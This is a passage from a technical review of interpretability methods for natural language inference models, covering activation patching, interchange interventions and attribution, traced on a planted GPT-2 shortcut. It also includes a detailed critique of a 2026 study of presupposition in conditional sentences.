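The entailment margins of the four lawyer sentences measure the two cues directly. The table gives invented margins for two models, with the hypothesis "Theo has a lawyer" throughout:

| Premise | Correct label | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theo will phone his lawyer. | entailment | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Theo will phone a lawyer. | neutral | 3.6 | −2.0 |
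| Theo will phone his attorney. | entailment | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| Theo will phone an attorney. | neutral | 0.5 | −2.3 |

The trigger effect is the average change in margin when "his" replaces "a" or "an". The overlap effect is the average change when "lawyer" replaces "attorney":

trigger effect = [(his lawyer − a lawyer) + (his attorney − an attorney)] / 2

overlap effect = [(his lawyer − his attorney) + (a lawyer − an attorney)] / 2

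Model 1 has a trigger effect of 0.4 and an overlap effect of 3.1, while Model 2 has a trigger effect of 5.9 and an overlap effect of 0.4. The margin is a log ratio of probabilities, so the possessive multiplies the ratio of entailment to neutral probability by about 1.5 in Model 1 and about 365 in Model 2. Both models have a margin of 4.0 on the first sentence, so testing that sentence alone would not have revealed this difference.

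In each model, the two effects add up to the difference between "his lawyer" and "an attorney" (3.5 in Model 1 and 6.3 in Model 2), much as IG scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). Unlike an IG score, each effect is the average of two differences that a researcher can inspect. In Model 2, the possessive adds 6.0 with "lawyer" and 5.8 with "attorney", so its effect barely depends on overlap. If it added 6.0 with "lawyer" and 0 with "attorney", the model would be using the possessive only when the noun repeats, but the average of 3.0 would not show this. If either cue were enough on its own, the possessive would add nothing with "lawyer" and a lot with "attorney".

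These effects may not measure exactly what their names suggest. Part of the overlap effect may come from a model's failure to treat "attorney" as a synonym of "lawyer", and a large trigger effect may come from the word "his" rather than from possession. The synonym pair and the dentist sentence test for these possibilities.

Once we know these effects, attribution adds little information about how much the model relies on the trigger. If "his" has a high score in Model 1 but changes the margin by only 0.4, the model is still not very sensitive to the trigger. Attribution is more useful for choosing the next edit. Model 1 has a margin of 0.5 for "an attorney", where neither cue is present, and a high score for "phone" in that sentence would be a reason to try other verbs. Attribution can also be used to screen thousands of natural sentences that have no edited versions, and to help choose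 where to intervene inside the model.

### Copying states between two runs

Changing the input reveals whether the label depends on the possessive, but not which parts of the model carry its effect. Activation patching investigates this by copying an internal state from one run into another:

1. Run the model on "Theo will phone his lawyer" and store its internal states.
2. Run it on "Theo will phone a lawyer", with the same hypothesis, and record the margin.
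3. Repeat the second run, but overwrite one state with the stored one, for example the vector at the position of "a" after layer 4. Let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Record how far the margin moves towards its value for "his lawyer".

Researchers often express the result as a proportion:

recovery = (patched margin − margin for "a lawyer") / (margin for "his lawyer" − margin for "a lawyer")

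If the patch raises Model 2's margin from −2.0 to 2.5, recovery is 4.5/6.0, or 75%. The two premises need the same number of tokens so that their token positions correspond.

Recovery can reach 100% without being informative. Before the first layer, overwriting the vector for "a" with the one for "his" is the same as editing the word. After the last layer of an encoder whose classifier uses only the start marker, patching that marker copies the classifier's entire input. Patching the layers in between is more informative because it can show whether the effect of "his" moves to "lawyer", then to the hypothesis or the start marker.

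A patch can also go the other way, from "a lawyer" into "his lawyer", to see whether it destroys the effect. The two directions can give different results. If either of two heads can produce the effect alone, restoring one brings it back, but disrupting one changes nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats a circuit, a set of components that together produce a behaviour, as well supported only if patching restores the behaviour, removing the circuit destroys it and the effect transfers to new examples.

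Two controls from *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) would help. One patches the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the proposed circuit. The other takes the stored states from a prompt that follows the same rule with different words. For the lawyer pair, that prompt could be "Paul will phone his dentist" with "Paul has a dentist". If states from this prompt also restore the margin, the copied state doesn't depend on the particular words. It might represent possession in general or just the answer.

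### Swaps that test a particular rule

An interchange intervention uses the same copying operation to test a prediction. The researcher proposes a rule with an intermediate result, works out how the label should change if that result changed, and checks whether copying a state has the predicted effect.

In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) applied this to NLI. Their dataset, MoNLI, contains 2,678 sentence pairs that differ in one noun, such as "The three children are not holding plants" and "The three children are not holding flowers". Holding flowers entails holding plants, but "not" reverses the entailment. BERT fine-tuned on SNLI scored 94.4% on pairs without "not" and 2.2% on pairs with it, so it was apparently comparing the nouns and ignoring the negation. After further fine-tuning on negated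 pairs, it scored 90.0% on negated pairs that used other nouns.

The proposed rule is to determine whether one noun entails the other, then reverse the answer if the sentences contain "not". If a vector in BERT stores the relation between the nouns, replacing it with the vector from a sentence pair with the opposite relation should reverse the label, while using one from a pair with the same relation should leave the label unchanged. The researchers picked the most promising of 36 locations, the hypothesis noun in layer 3, and tried every combination of two sentence pairs, about 7 million swaps.

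Every swap had the predicted effect within groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 pairs. If swaps had random effects, the expected number of such groups with more than 20 pairs would be below 10⁻⁸, so the result is very unlikely to be chance. However, the largest group makes up less than 4% of the dataset and covers only 13 of the 69 more specific nouns.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) later found much closer agreement by swapping only part of a vector. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, they used gradient descent to find directions in BERT's start-marker vector that behaved like the relation between the nouns. Swapping the vector's components along those directions in layer 9 had the predicted effect 100% of the time.

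Even this result did not mean that BERT had computed the relation, because the researchers could divide those directions into two parts that stored the identities of the two nouns. Swaps based on this division worked 97–98% of the time. By contrast, when the researchers studied a small network trained to compare pairs of objects and looked for an object's identity within the directions that stored "these two are equal", swaps worked only about half the time, which is chance. Word overlap is open to the same ambiguity, since a state that seems to store "the same noun occurs twice" may store only the two nouns, which later layers then compare.

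The lawyer sentences allow a similar test. Suppose a researcher copies a state from the pair "Theo will phone his lawyer" and "Theo has a lawyer" into the run for "Theo will phone a lawyer" and "Theo has no lawyer". The correct label for the receiving pair is neutral. The effect of the swap depends on what the state contains:

| Content of the copied state | Expected label after the swap |
|---|---|
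| Theo has a lawyer | contradiction |
| "Lawyer" occurs in both sentences | no change |
| The finished answer | entailment |

A state that stored only the word "his" might also produce contradiction. Repeating the swap with "Theo will phone his dentist" as the source premise would test this, since having a dentist doesn't conflict with having no lawyer.

Searching for directions makes a good fit easier to find and therefore less convincing. In the 2023 study, Geiger and colleagues also searched an untrained network with random weights. When its hidden layer was much larger than its input, they found directions that controlled the output better than chance.

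Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, cite a stronger warning from earlier work that any network can be made to fit any algorithm if the mapping between states and rules is unrestricted. They studied texts such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green", and looked for directions in the model's internal states that determined which colour it would give. To guard against this problem, they allowed only linear mappings, compared the results with random directions and tested whether directions learned in one kind of context worked in others.

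They did transfer between counterfactual, belief, fictional and temporal contexts, with a transfer index of 0.71–0.89 across three model families. This is relevant to projection, where a model must work out whether information inside a belief or a conditional also holds outside it. Azin and colleagues, for example, include belief contexts among their edits. But the colours in Steele's texts are asserted, not presupposed, so the result doesn't show how models handle triggers.

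### Tracing actor names through GPT-2

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, combined input edits, patching and attribution on a planted shortcut. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify short extracts from film reviews as positive or negative. In about 0.3% of the 24,862 training extracts, they inserted the name of a "good" actor into a positive review or a "bad" actor into a negative one. They then changed only the names in the test reviews:

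| Test reviews | Original name | Good actor | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% | 33.4% | 87.4% |

A misleading name lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points on average, so the input edits alone established that the model relied on names.

To find out how, the researchers used path patching, a variant in which a copied state affects only chosen later components. They replaced the bad actor's name in 200 positive reviews with random names of the same gender and token length. The three attention heads with the largest direct effects on the label were near the end of the network, led by head 11.2 in the last layer and followed by 10.10 and 10.6. Head 11.2 attended more to the planted name than to random names, and the information it copied from that name favoured the associated label. A second round of patching traced the heads' input mainly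 to the first layer's feed-forward network, which processes each position separately.

The researchers then tested whether this circuit was enough to reproduce the shortcut. They ran reviews with random names but copied in the circuit's states from runs with the bad actor:

| Test reviews | Random name | Bad actor | Random name with patched circuit | Share of the effect restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
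| Positive | 83.1% | 63.5% | 72.1% | 57% |
| Negative | 72.2% | 88.8% | 83.6% | 69% |

The circuit therefore accounts for more than half of the shortcut, but the remaining 43% and 31% must come from other components or from interactions with them.

Switching off the heads with the largest effects on the label reduced the average accuracy loss caused by misleading names from 30 points to 6. Accuracy with the original names changed by less than one point. The bad actor's name now lowered accuracy by less than one point in positive reviews, but the good actor's name still lowered it by about 11 points in negative ones.

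The researchers also turned the heads into an attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution:

score of token i = Σ over selected heads of (attention weight from the last position to i) × (effect of i's transformed vector on the label difference)

For an NLI decoder, the label difference could be the entailment margin. If a head gives "his" a weight of 0.2, and the vector it takes from "his" would raise the margin by 3, that head contributes 0.6 to the score. The vector-length method of Kobayashi and colleagues also accounts for what a head transfers, but this method also shows whether the transfer pushes toward or away from a label. This method distinguished planted names from random names better than IG did. LIME ordered the two groups about as well as this method but left a smaller gap between them.

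Each score belongs to a position, which may contain information from earlier words. For the rating "4/10", the method favoured "10" because the model could evaluate the rating only after processing both numbers. In "his lawyer", the possessive's effect could appear on "lawyer" and look like overlap. Eshuijs and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that their findings may not extend to other shortcuts. Overlap differs from an actor's name, which is a cue by itself, because the model must compare two positions to detect it. Eshuijs and colleagues also found that rarer shortcuts involved more components, so shortcuts learned from ordinary data may be harder to locate.

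### Recent work on negation and unstated constraints

A model can process a word correctly and still answer from a shortcut. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open models prompts such as "An animal that cannot fly is a". The models preferred the right answer on 92–97% of the prompts without negation but only 45–58% of the negated prompts. Yet adding the negation shifted the scores in the right direction in 95–98% of cases. Similarly, Model 1's trigger effect of 0.4 is in the right direction but too small to change its label.

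The researchers then let the last position attend only to itself and the first token from a chosen layer onward. This raised accuracy on negated prompts by 8 to 21 points, which implies that attention in the later layers had been promoting the wrong answer. The gains are somewhat optimistic because the researchers report the best layer for each model. They also used path patching to locate middle layers that carried the negation, around layer 14 in Llama 3.1 8B.

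Work on pragmatic inference has found a similar gap between the information a model contains and the information it uses. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked models questions with an unstated requirement, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, where the car has to be present. A simple classifier predicted from the models' internal states whether the requirement applied, with 94.5% accuracy for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B.

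The researchers then copied the final token's state from a prompt that spelled out the requirement. In Qwen3-14B, this raised the right answer's lead over the shortcut answer from 1.40 to 7.78 in log probability. On matched prompts without the requirement, the lead fell by only 0.84, so the patch was not just pushing every prompt towards one answer. In GPT-OSS-20B, the same intervention lowered the lead by 0.07. Detecting "his" in a model's states with a classifier would therefore be weak evidence that the model uses the word. But the GPT-OSS-20B result is not conclusive, because Li and colleagues patched one layer at a time and note that patching several might have worked.

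An intervention on NLI itself had a much smaller effect. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* identified heads in Gemma 3 1B that help link a word such as "what" to the verb it belongs with. Multiplying their activations by 1.5 raised accuracy on HANS by 2.6 points, to 54.9%, and multiplying them by 0.8 lowered it by 0.7 points. The model stayed close to chance, so this reveals little about how it handles overlap. None of these studies patched a possessive or another presupposition trigger.

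### Unnatural states, backup pathways and interactions

Input edits have one clear advantage over patching, because an edited input such as "Theo will phone a lawyer" is an ordinary sentence. A patched run combines states from two sentences, and the combination may never occur in normal use. If a researcher copies the vector for "lawyer" from the run with "his" but leaves "a" in place, later layers receive evidence for both premises at once. The margin could then fall because the two conflict.

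Backup pathways cause the opposite error. Eshuijs and colleagues also warn that an important component can seem unimportant because later heads compensate for its loss. Zhou and colleagues patched several layers together for the negation prompts because different layers might perform overlapping functions.

Patching one component at a time can also miss interactions. Suppose head A detects the possessive, head B detects the repeated noun, and the model answers entailment only if both are active. In a run on "Theo will phone an attorney", restoring either head alone doesn't change the answer, but restoring both changes it to entailment.

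In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) calculated how much single patches can miss in an idealised case where the connections between components are linear. If the output is a cubic polynomial of two components, it has 10 coefficients, but single patches can determine only 7 independent combinations of them, leaving 30% undetermined. With five components, single patches can determine only 16 of the 56 independent combinations, leaving 71.4% undetermined.

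They propose a direct test of whether B's effect stays the same after A changes:

change in B's effect = [F(A changed, B replaced) − F(A changed, B original)] − [F(A original, B replaced) − F(A original, B original)]

If replacing B changes the margin by 0.5 when A is in its original state but by 0.1 after A changes, the difference between the two effects is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. Ordinary single patches don't measure the second effect, because the model normally recomputes B when A changes.

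Changing one part of a model may have only a small effect on another. In a GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences with the right name, Kadu and colleagues changed one attention head and found that the effect of a later head changed by a median of 2.62% of its typical size. A replication on 24 new prompts also met their criteria for a small change. They still call the finding exploratory, and it concerns one connection in a small model, so a researcher studying possessives would need to repeat the test.

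### Cost and cheaper approximations

The number of forward passes in full patching grows with the number of examples times the number of components (*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, 2025). For 400 sentence pairs, patching the 144 heads of the smaller BERT takes 57,600 passes. Patching the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B would take 409,600, not counting joint patches.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects from gradients:

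estimated effect = Σₖ (donor valueₖ − original valueₖ) × ∂F/∂(original valueₖ)

One backward pass provides the gradients for every component. The formula resembles gradient times input, with internal states in place of embeddings. Like gradient times input, it misses both cues when either alone would be enough to support the prediction. Variants that average the gradient along a path, as integrated gradients (IG) does, reduce this error.

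The approximation can work well in large models. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared the approximation's estimates with full patching of single heads in Llama 3.1 70B and found a correlation of 0.98. Of the top 20 heads, 19 were the same under both methods. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.60, so the order of the less important heads was much less reliable.

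Such approximations don't always work. In preliminary tests for *Failure by Interference* (2025), which studied errors with balanced parentheses, they did not find circuits that accounted for the models' performance, and the researchers returned to full patching. For the lawyer sentences, a reasonable compromise is to shortlist heads with the approximation, then patch each of them in full on a separate set of sentences. A sample of heads from outside the shortlist should also be patched in full on that set, to check whether the approximation missed any that matter.

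## A worked assessment of a study on conditional sentences

In March 2026, Azin and colleagues released a study that tests four language models on the proviso problem and uses integrated gradients (IG) and attention to explain the models' answers. It appeared in the proceedings of LREC 2026, a conference on language resources. Azin and colleagues conclude that the models mostly agree with people about what a conditional presupposes, but by matching surface patterns rather than interpreting the trigger. The sentence pairs are public, so readers can check this conclusion against individual items.

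### CONFER and its five types of conditional

The sentences come from CONFER, a dataset that Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Let's CONFER*. Every conditional has the form "If A, B", where B contains a possessive or "again" that introduces a presupposition p. The five types differ in how A relates to p:

| Type | Relation between A and p | Example | Label when the hypothesis is p |
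|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and p are equivalent | If Guy has a daughter, he'll bring his daughter to the party. | neutral |
| 2 | A entails p, but not the reverse | If the king has a son over 30, the king's son is bald. | neutral |
| 3 | p entails A, but not the reverse | If John has children, he will bring his son to the party. | neutral |
| 4 | A makes p likely | If John is a scuba diver, he'll bring his wetsuit. | varies |
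| 5 | A and p are unrelated | If John flies to Toronto, his sister will pick him up. | entailment |

In Types 1 and 2, the if-clause already supplies p, so the speaker doesn't take it for granted. In Type 5, the if-clause is unrelated to p, and listeners infer p outright. Type 4 is less settled. The March study labels the wetsuit sentence as entailment, but the CONFER paper labels "If George has a dog, I wonder how loud George's dog barks", also listed as Type 4, as neutral. The if-clause of the dog sentence is identical to p, so the sentence fits Type 1 better.

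For CONFER, GPT-3.5 wrote 3,600 conditionals from templates designed by two linguists. Each also appears under negation, in a question and after "Sam believes that", which makes 14,400 pairs with p as the hypothesis. A contradictory hypothesis for each plain conditional brings the total to 18,000. One linguist labelled all the pairs and a second annotator labelled 20% of them, with 99.86% agreement, far higher than on SNLI or NOPE. The two annotators were probably applying the same rule to each type of sentence, which is easier than judging each sentence separately.

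### From 900 pairs to about 8,500

For the March study, Azin and colleagues selected 900 CONFER pairs, all labelled entailment. In half of them, A plausibly supports p, as in the wetsuit sentence. The researchers call these pairs dependent, and the trigger is always a possessive. In the other half, A and p are unrelated, and the trigger is either a possessive or "again".

Editing these sentences produced ConditionalNLI's *PROVISER*, a dataset of about 8,500 pairs on the sharing site Hugging Face. It has four subsets:

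| Subset | What changes | Example premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | If Matt is a scuba diver, he'll bring his wetsuit. | Matt has a wetsuit. | entailment |
| 2 | Sentence structure | Sarah believes her friend is upstairs. | Sarah has a friend. | entailment |
| 3 | Trigger phrase | If Nadia attends the conference, she'll never watch Titanic again. | Nadia has watched Star Wars. | neutral |
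| 4 | Context | If Sarah attends a movie festival, she'll never watch Star Wars again. | Sarah has watched Star Wars before. | entailment |

Subset 2 contains three edited versions of each original. One adds a second event to the if-clause, another rephrases the conditional with "either ... or", and the third puts the trigger under a verb of belief.

Subset 3 contains two edits of each original, labelled "somewhat related" and "unrelated". For the hypothesis "Matt has a wetsuit", Matt will bring "his garment" in the somewhat related premise. The unrelated premise is "If Matt is a scuba diver, John's friend will bring her wetsuit".

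Subset 4 varies how well the context fits the rest of the sentence. With "again", the edit replaces an unrelated if-clause, such as "attends the conference", with a related one, such as "attends a movie festival". With possessives, the edit can instead change the main clause, for example what Ali's brother will do.

Only one computational linguist checked the edits, so there is no measure of agreement for the new labels. The 8,500 pairs also all derive from the same 900 sentences, so they amount to far fewer than 8,500 independent tests.

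Every pair also has a label for what satisfaction theory predicts, which is always neutral. On the original pairs, the human label is always entailment, so accuracy against the human labels is the percentage of entailment answers and accuracy against the theory labels is the percentage of neutral answers. A model that scores 100% on one must therefore score 0% on the other. The theory label is also doubtful for the belief edits, because "Sarah believes her friend is upstairs" is no longer a conditional.

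### Results before and after fine-tuning

The four models are RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-large, both in versions fine-tuned on MultiNLI, and two small decoders, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Azin and colleagues first tested them without further training (zero-shot), then fine-tuned all four on CONFER's training set for one pass. The saliency and attention results come from the fine-tuned models. In the table, accuracy is against the human labels:

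| Test | Zero-shot | After fine-tuning on CONFER |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | RoBERTa and DeBERTa 100%, Llama 74–86%, Gemma poor | RoBERTa and DeBERTa 99–100% |
| Structural edits | RoBERTa and DeBERTa above 90% | RoBERTa and DeBERTa 99–100%, modest drops for Llama and Gemma |
| Changed triggers | 24–52% | Mostly below 40% |
| Changed contexts, possessives | RoBERTa and DeBERTa above 90% for Subset 4 as a whole | About 100% |
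| Changed contexts, "again" | Above 80% except for Gemma | Llama 47%, the others below 15% |

After fine-tuning, accuracy on changed triggers depended heavily on the type of sentence:

| Sentence type | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent, possessive | 22% | below 15% | below 15% | below 15% |
| Independent, possessive | above 35% | 0% | above 80% | above 35% |
| Independent, "again" | below 4% | below 4% | below 4% | below 4% |

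In their conclusion, the researchers give RoBERTa's accuracy on this subset as 20% to 50%, which does not fit its result on "again".

RoBERTa's trigger ratios on the structural edits ranged from 11 to 17, while DeBERTa's stayed below 1. Llama's and Gemma's varied more and were sometimes negative. Neither the structural edits nor the changed triggers altered the ratios significantly. But when "again" sentences got a new context, attention from K1 (the noun phrase in the hypothesis) to K2 (the context phrase) fell, and attention from K2 to special tokens rose.

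The strongest argument for the study's conclusion rests on the models' answers rather than on saliency. Models that were right about nearly every original still answered "entailment" after an edit removed the support for it. A reader who understands "she'll never watch Titanic again" infers that Nadia has seen Titanic, not that she has seen Star Wars. If a model infers both, its success on the originals is poor evidence that it works out what each sentence presupposes. The saliency results also show that two models can reach the same accuracy with very different trigger ratios, and the results on contexts show that fine-tuning can create a failure in models that previously did well.

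### How much a constant answer explains

A model that always answered entailment would also do very well on much of this test. The table compares it with the fine-tuned DeBERTa:

| Pairs | Always entailment | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Originals and structural edits | about 100% | 99–100% |
| Changed triggers, dependent possessives | 0% | below 15% |
| Changed triggers, independent possessives | 0% | 0% |
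| Changed triggers, "again" | 0% | below 4% |
| Changed contexts, possessives | 100% | about 100% |
| Changed contexts, "again" | 100% | below 15% |

DeBERTa answered neutral on most "again" sentences with a changed context, so it was not answering entailment to everything. But the rest of its results are close to what always answering entailment would produce, so they provide almost no evidence that it used the possessive. RoBERTa and Llama often changed their label on the possessives when the trigger phrase changed, so they were not giving a constant answer there.

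CONFER already contained good controls for this problem. "If Guy has a daughter, he'll bring his daughter to the party" has both the possessive and the repeated noun, but the hypothesis "Guy has a daughter" is neutral. Before fine-tuning on CONFER, RoBERTa's recall (the proportion of items it labelled correctly) was only 0.43 to 0.49 on Types 1 to 3. On Type 5, it was 0.85 for possessives and 1.00 for "again". This suggests RoBERTa tended to infer p even when the if-clause supplied it. Adding Types 1 to 3 to the March study would have shown whether the trigger ratios also differed.

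The opposite bias can make a model look as if it follows satisfaction theory. In the CONFER paper, Azin and colleagues prompted Llama 3 8B with the March study's definitions of the three answers. Its recall was 0.75 to 0.92 on Types 1 to 3, but 0.12 on Type 5 possessives and 0.03 on Type 5 with "again". It was probably answering neutral to almost everything. GPT-4o's recall was only 0.54 and 0.35 on the two Type 5 groups. The finding that models' answers match people's judgments rather than the theory's predictions therefore holds for RoBERTa and DeBERTa, but not for language models in general.

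### What the models did with changed triggers

The changed-trigger pairs in *PROVISER* come in sets of three. For the hypothesis "Abigail has selected a winner before", the label is entailment when the premise is that she'll never "select a winner again", and neutral when the premise is that she'll never "select a champion again" or "select a book to read again".

Some of the neutral labels look wrong. If Amelia will never "borrow a novel from Sina again", she has borrowed a novel, and therefore a book, from Sina. Yet the hypothesis that she has borrowed a book from Sina is labelled neutral. The same problem arises with "toy" and "product", and with "romantic partner" and "partner". Many readers would also infer "winner" from "champion", under the everyday standard that SNLI's annotators used. A model that answers entailment on these pairs may be right, even though the labels count its answers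 as errors.

Still, wrong labels can't explain the collapse in accuracy. Half the edited pairs are unrelated, so a model that scored 4% overall scored at most 8% on those, even if it got every somewhat related pair wrong. A few of the unrelated pairs have questionable labels too, but most are like the pair about the book and the winner, where neutral is plainly right.

The overlap rule does not explain the results with "again" either. "Winner" does not occur in "select a champion again", so the rule predicts neutral. It gets almost all the edited pairs right, whereas the models got almost all of them wrong. The models may instead have relied on the matching name and verb, or on the combination of "never ... again" in the premise with "has ... before" in the hypothesis.

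For possessives, the two kinds of edit could distinguish the overlap rule from a constant entailment answer. The overlap rule predicts neutral for "his garment" but entailment for "John's friend will bring her wetsuit", so it would score 50%, while always answering entailment would score 0%. The reported accuracies combine the two edits, so they don't show this difference.

The fine-tuning data may explain why the failure was worse for some triggers. CONFER's training file contains neutral pairs whose premise mentions Emily's best friend and whose hypothesis is "Emily has a sister". These pairs train a model to check what the person has, and they belong to the independent possessives, the group on which Llama exceeded 80%. By contrast, many neutral pairs with "again" have hypotheses that keep the event from the premise, such as "Linda conducted an interview with the actor again", so they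 don't train a model to change the label when the event is different. The fine-tuning data can't be the whole explanation, because DeBERTa had the same training and still scored 0% on independent possessives. Zero-shot accuracy for each sentence type would help to separate the effect of fine-tuning from the models' earlier behavior.

The training file also contains premises from the test, including "If Abigail finishes her presentation early, she'll never clean a bathtub again". Memorization may therefore explain some of the fine-tuned models' accuracy on such originals. This matters less for RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which already scored 100% on the originals without the extra training.

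### Were the "again" answers wrong?

Azin and colleagues blame fine-tuning for the low accuracy on "again" sentences with changed contexts. In CONFER, examples with a related if-clause followed by "again" often have the neutral label. They argue that the models learned this association and applied it where it doesn't hold. The comparison behind this claim is good because RoBERTa, DeBERTa and Llama all scored above 80% on the same examples before fine-tuning.

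However, some of the neutral answers are correct. One edited premise is "If Lisa test-drives a sports car, she'll never drive a sports car again". The hypothesis is that Lisa has driven a sports car before, and the label is entailment. But test-driving a sports car is driving one, so the if-clause supplies the earlier occasion that "again" requires. The premise can therefore be true even if Lisa has never driven a sports car before.

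CONFER has a Type 2 sentence with this structure, in which Tammy will never listen to a pop song again if she listens to this one, and its presupposition is neutral under CONFER's scheme. In another edited premise, Sarah roasts a chicken and will never cook a chicken again. In a third, Susan confirms an appointment with Tara in both halves, which makes it Type 1. By CONFER's standard, all three should be neutral.

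Many other edited if-clauses are related to p but don't entail it. For instance, attending a movie festival doesn't entail watching Star Wars. RoBERTa, DeBERTa and Gemma answered neutral on more than 85% of the edited pairs, so they must have applied the neutral label too widely. To measure how widely, a researcher would mark whether each if-clause entails p and report the two groups separately. A model that had learned CONFER's rule correctly would answer neutral when the if-clause entails p and entailment when it doesn't.

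### What the trigger ratios show

The researchers interpret the stable ratios on changed triggers as confirmation that models rely on the trigger's position rather than its meaning. But the edits in that subset varied the trigger's meaning and weren't designed to move it, so the results can't show that position mattered. Moving the same trigger phrase elsewhere in the sentence would test this directly.

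A model that understands the sentence might also produce a stable ratio. *PROVISER* marks the whole phrase as the trigger, such as "select a champion again". A model that compares "champion" with "winner" and answers neutral must use that phrase as much as one that answers entailment. Whether the phrase should then have positive or negative attribution depends on which score IG explains. As with the possession and overlap rules, different computations can produce the same attribution.

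On independent possessives, Llama answered neutral on more than 80% of the edited pairs after labelling the originals with high accuracy, so the edits must have changed its label in most cases. Yet its ratio did not change significantly. The researchers take a slight negative shift as a sign that Llama gave the trigger less importance, but a ratio that barely changes when a model's answers change so much can't show that other models ignored the edit. Even for those models, a p-value above 0.05 is not evidence that two sets of ratios are equivalent.

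The ratios don't predict robustness either. RoBERTa had the highest ratios and did better than DeBERTa on changed possessives, a contrast the researchers treat as meaningful. But Llama did best on independent possessives, though its ratios were variable and sometimes negative, and RoBERTa failed on "again" despite its high ratios.

RoBERTa's ratios of 11 to 17 are also surprisingly high for long trigger phrases. The Abigail pair has roughly 27 tokens, four of them in the marked phrase, so its ratio can't exceed about 7 unless some scores are negative. If the researchers marked phrases the same way for the structural edits, ratios above 11 on "again" sentences could only come from negative scores or from including padding tokens in the average.

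Readers can't settle this without the missing IG settings. The paper also doesn't specify whether the fine-tuned decoders had a classification layer or still answered with a letter, a difference that would change the score IG explains. The *PROVISER* files on Hugging Face are tables of sentence pairs, with columns for labels and marked phrases but not for attribution scores or settings. The paper links to a GitHub repository for its experimental results, so anyone repeating the analysis could look there for the code.

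### What the attention shifts show

Azin and colleagues report that K2 gave significantly more attention to special tokens in all four models after the "again" contexts changed. The p-value was below 0.001 for Llama, Gemma and DeBERTa, but for RoBERTa they give only p < 0.08. Their threshold was 0.05, so the result is established for three models at most. RoBERTa's accuracy also fell below 15%, so it failed without a significant shift in this measure.

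The fall in attention from K1 to K2 is hard to interpret. The measure is meant to detect stronger connections between related phrases, yet it fell when the context became more closely related to the hypothesis. This may be partly due to how the phrases were marked. In one pair, K2 is "Scarlett finishes her work early" in the original and "bakes a Swedish pastry" in the edited version. Only the original phrase includes Scarlett's name, which also appears in the hypothesis. In other cases the marking stops too early, as in "calls Natalie in". Such differences could change the attention score even if the model treated the sentences identically.

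Attention to special tokens also has the problems of attention sinks, and in Llama and Gemma the context phrase can't attend to the "again" that follows it. Llama got 47% of the edited pairs right, so a simple further check would be to compare its attention on correct and incorrect answers. If the shift was equally large in both groups, it would not explain the errors. Copying the attention heads' outputs from an original sentence into the edited one would then test whether any shift affected the label.

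### Human ratings and the entailment labels

The March study measured agreement with labels from CONFER, not with a sample of readers. *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (Azin, Yu and colleagues, May 2026) provides such a sample for possessives. In that study, 120 people read 90 conditionals and rated from 0 to 7 how likely the presupposed possession was. Sixty of them also read a line of background, such as where the person was from.

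The conditionals combined three levels of how common the possession is with three levels of how relevant the if-clause is to it. For the group without background, the researchers' statistical model gives the following average ratings:

| Possession | Relevant if-clause | Somewhat relevant | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely, such as a smartphone | 5.34 | 5.28 | 4.98 |
| Moderately likely, such as a brother | 5.43 | 5.17 | 4.50 |
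| Unlikely, such as a wetsuit | 4.99 | 4.70 | 3.90 |

Conditionals with an irrelevant if-clause resemble the independent sentences in the March study, and those with a relevant one resemble the dependent sentences. People gave lower ratings to conditionals with an irrelevant if-clause at every level. The classic examples suggest the reverse, that an unrelated if-clause should lead listeners to infer the presupposition outright. The rating of 3.90 for unlikely possessions is only just above the middle of the scale. The March study gives all these kinds of sentence the same entailment label.

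The ratings measure how likely p is, not whether the sentence implies it, so they don't show that those labels are wrong. People could rate a smartphone as likely just because nearly everyone has one. An earlier part of the study helps to separate prior likelihood from what the sentence implies. Thirty people rated the same possessions without a conditional, for example how likely a random vegetarian is to have a stamp collection. The average was 2.76 for irrelevant descriptions like this one, well below the 3.90 to 4.98 for conditionals with irrelevant if-clauses. People therefore seem to have inferred something from the possessive, although the two tasks were worded differently.

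With relevant descriptions, the average rating without a conditional was 5.52, slightly higher than the ratings for the corresponding conditionals. For the wetsuit sentence, then, readers may think that Jack has a wetsuit largely because scuba divers usually do. A model could give the right answer for the same reason without using "his". The dependent sentences are therefore a weak test of whether a model uses the trigger.

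Azin and colleagues also asked four models, none of them still current, for ratings and step-by-step explanations. GPT-5 gave a 6 to the sentence about Jack, who will bring his wetsuit if he is a scuba diver, and also to one about Sara, who will bring hers if she likes coffee. Its explanation mentioned the possessive and general knowledge about ownership, but not whether the if-clause made a wetsuit more likely. The researchers see this as reliance on lexical cues.

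However, GPT-5 was right both times by the March study's labels, under which both hypotheses would count as entailment because of the possessive. Inferring p from the possessive regardless of the if-clause is therefore the desired behaviour in one study and a sign of shallow processing in the other. A version with "a wetsuit" in place of the possessive would show whether GPT-5 was responding to it.

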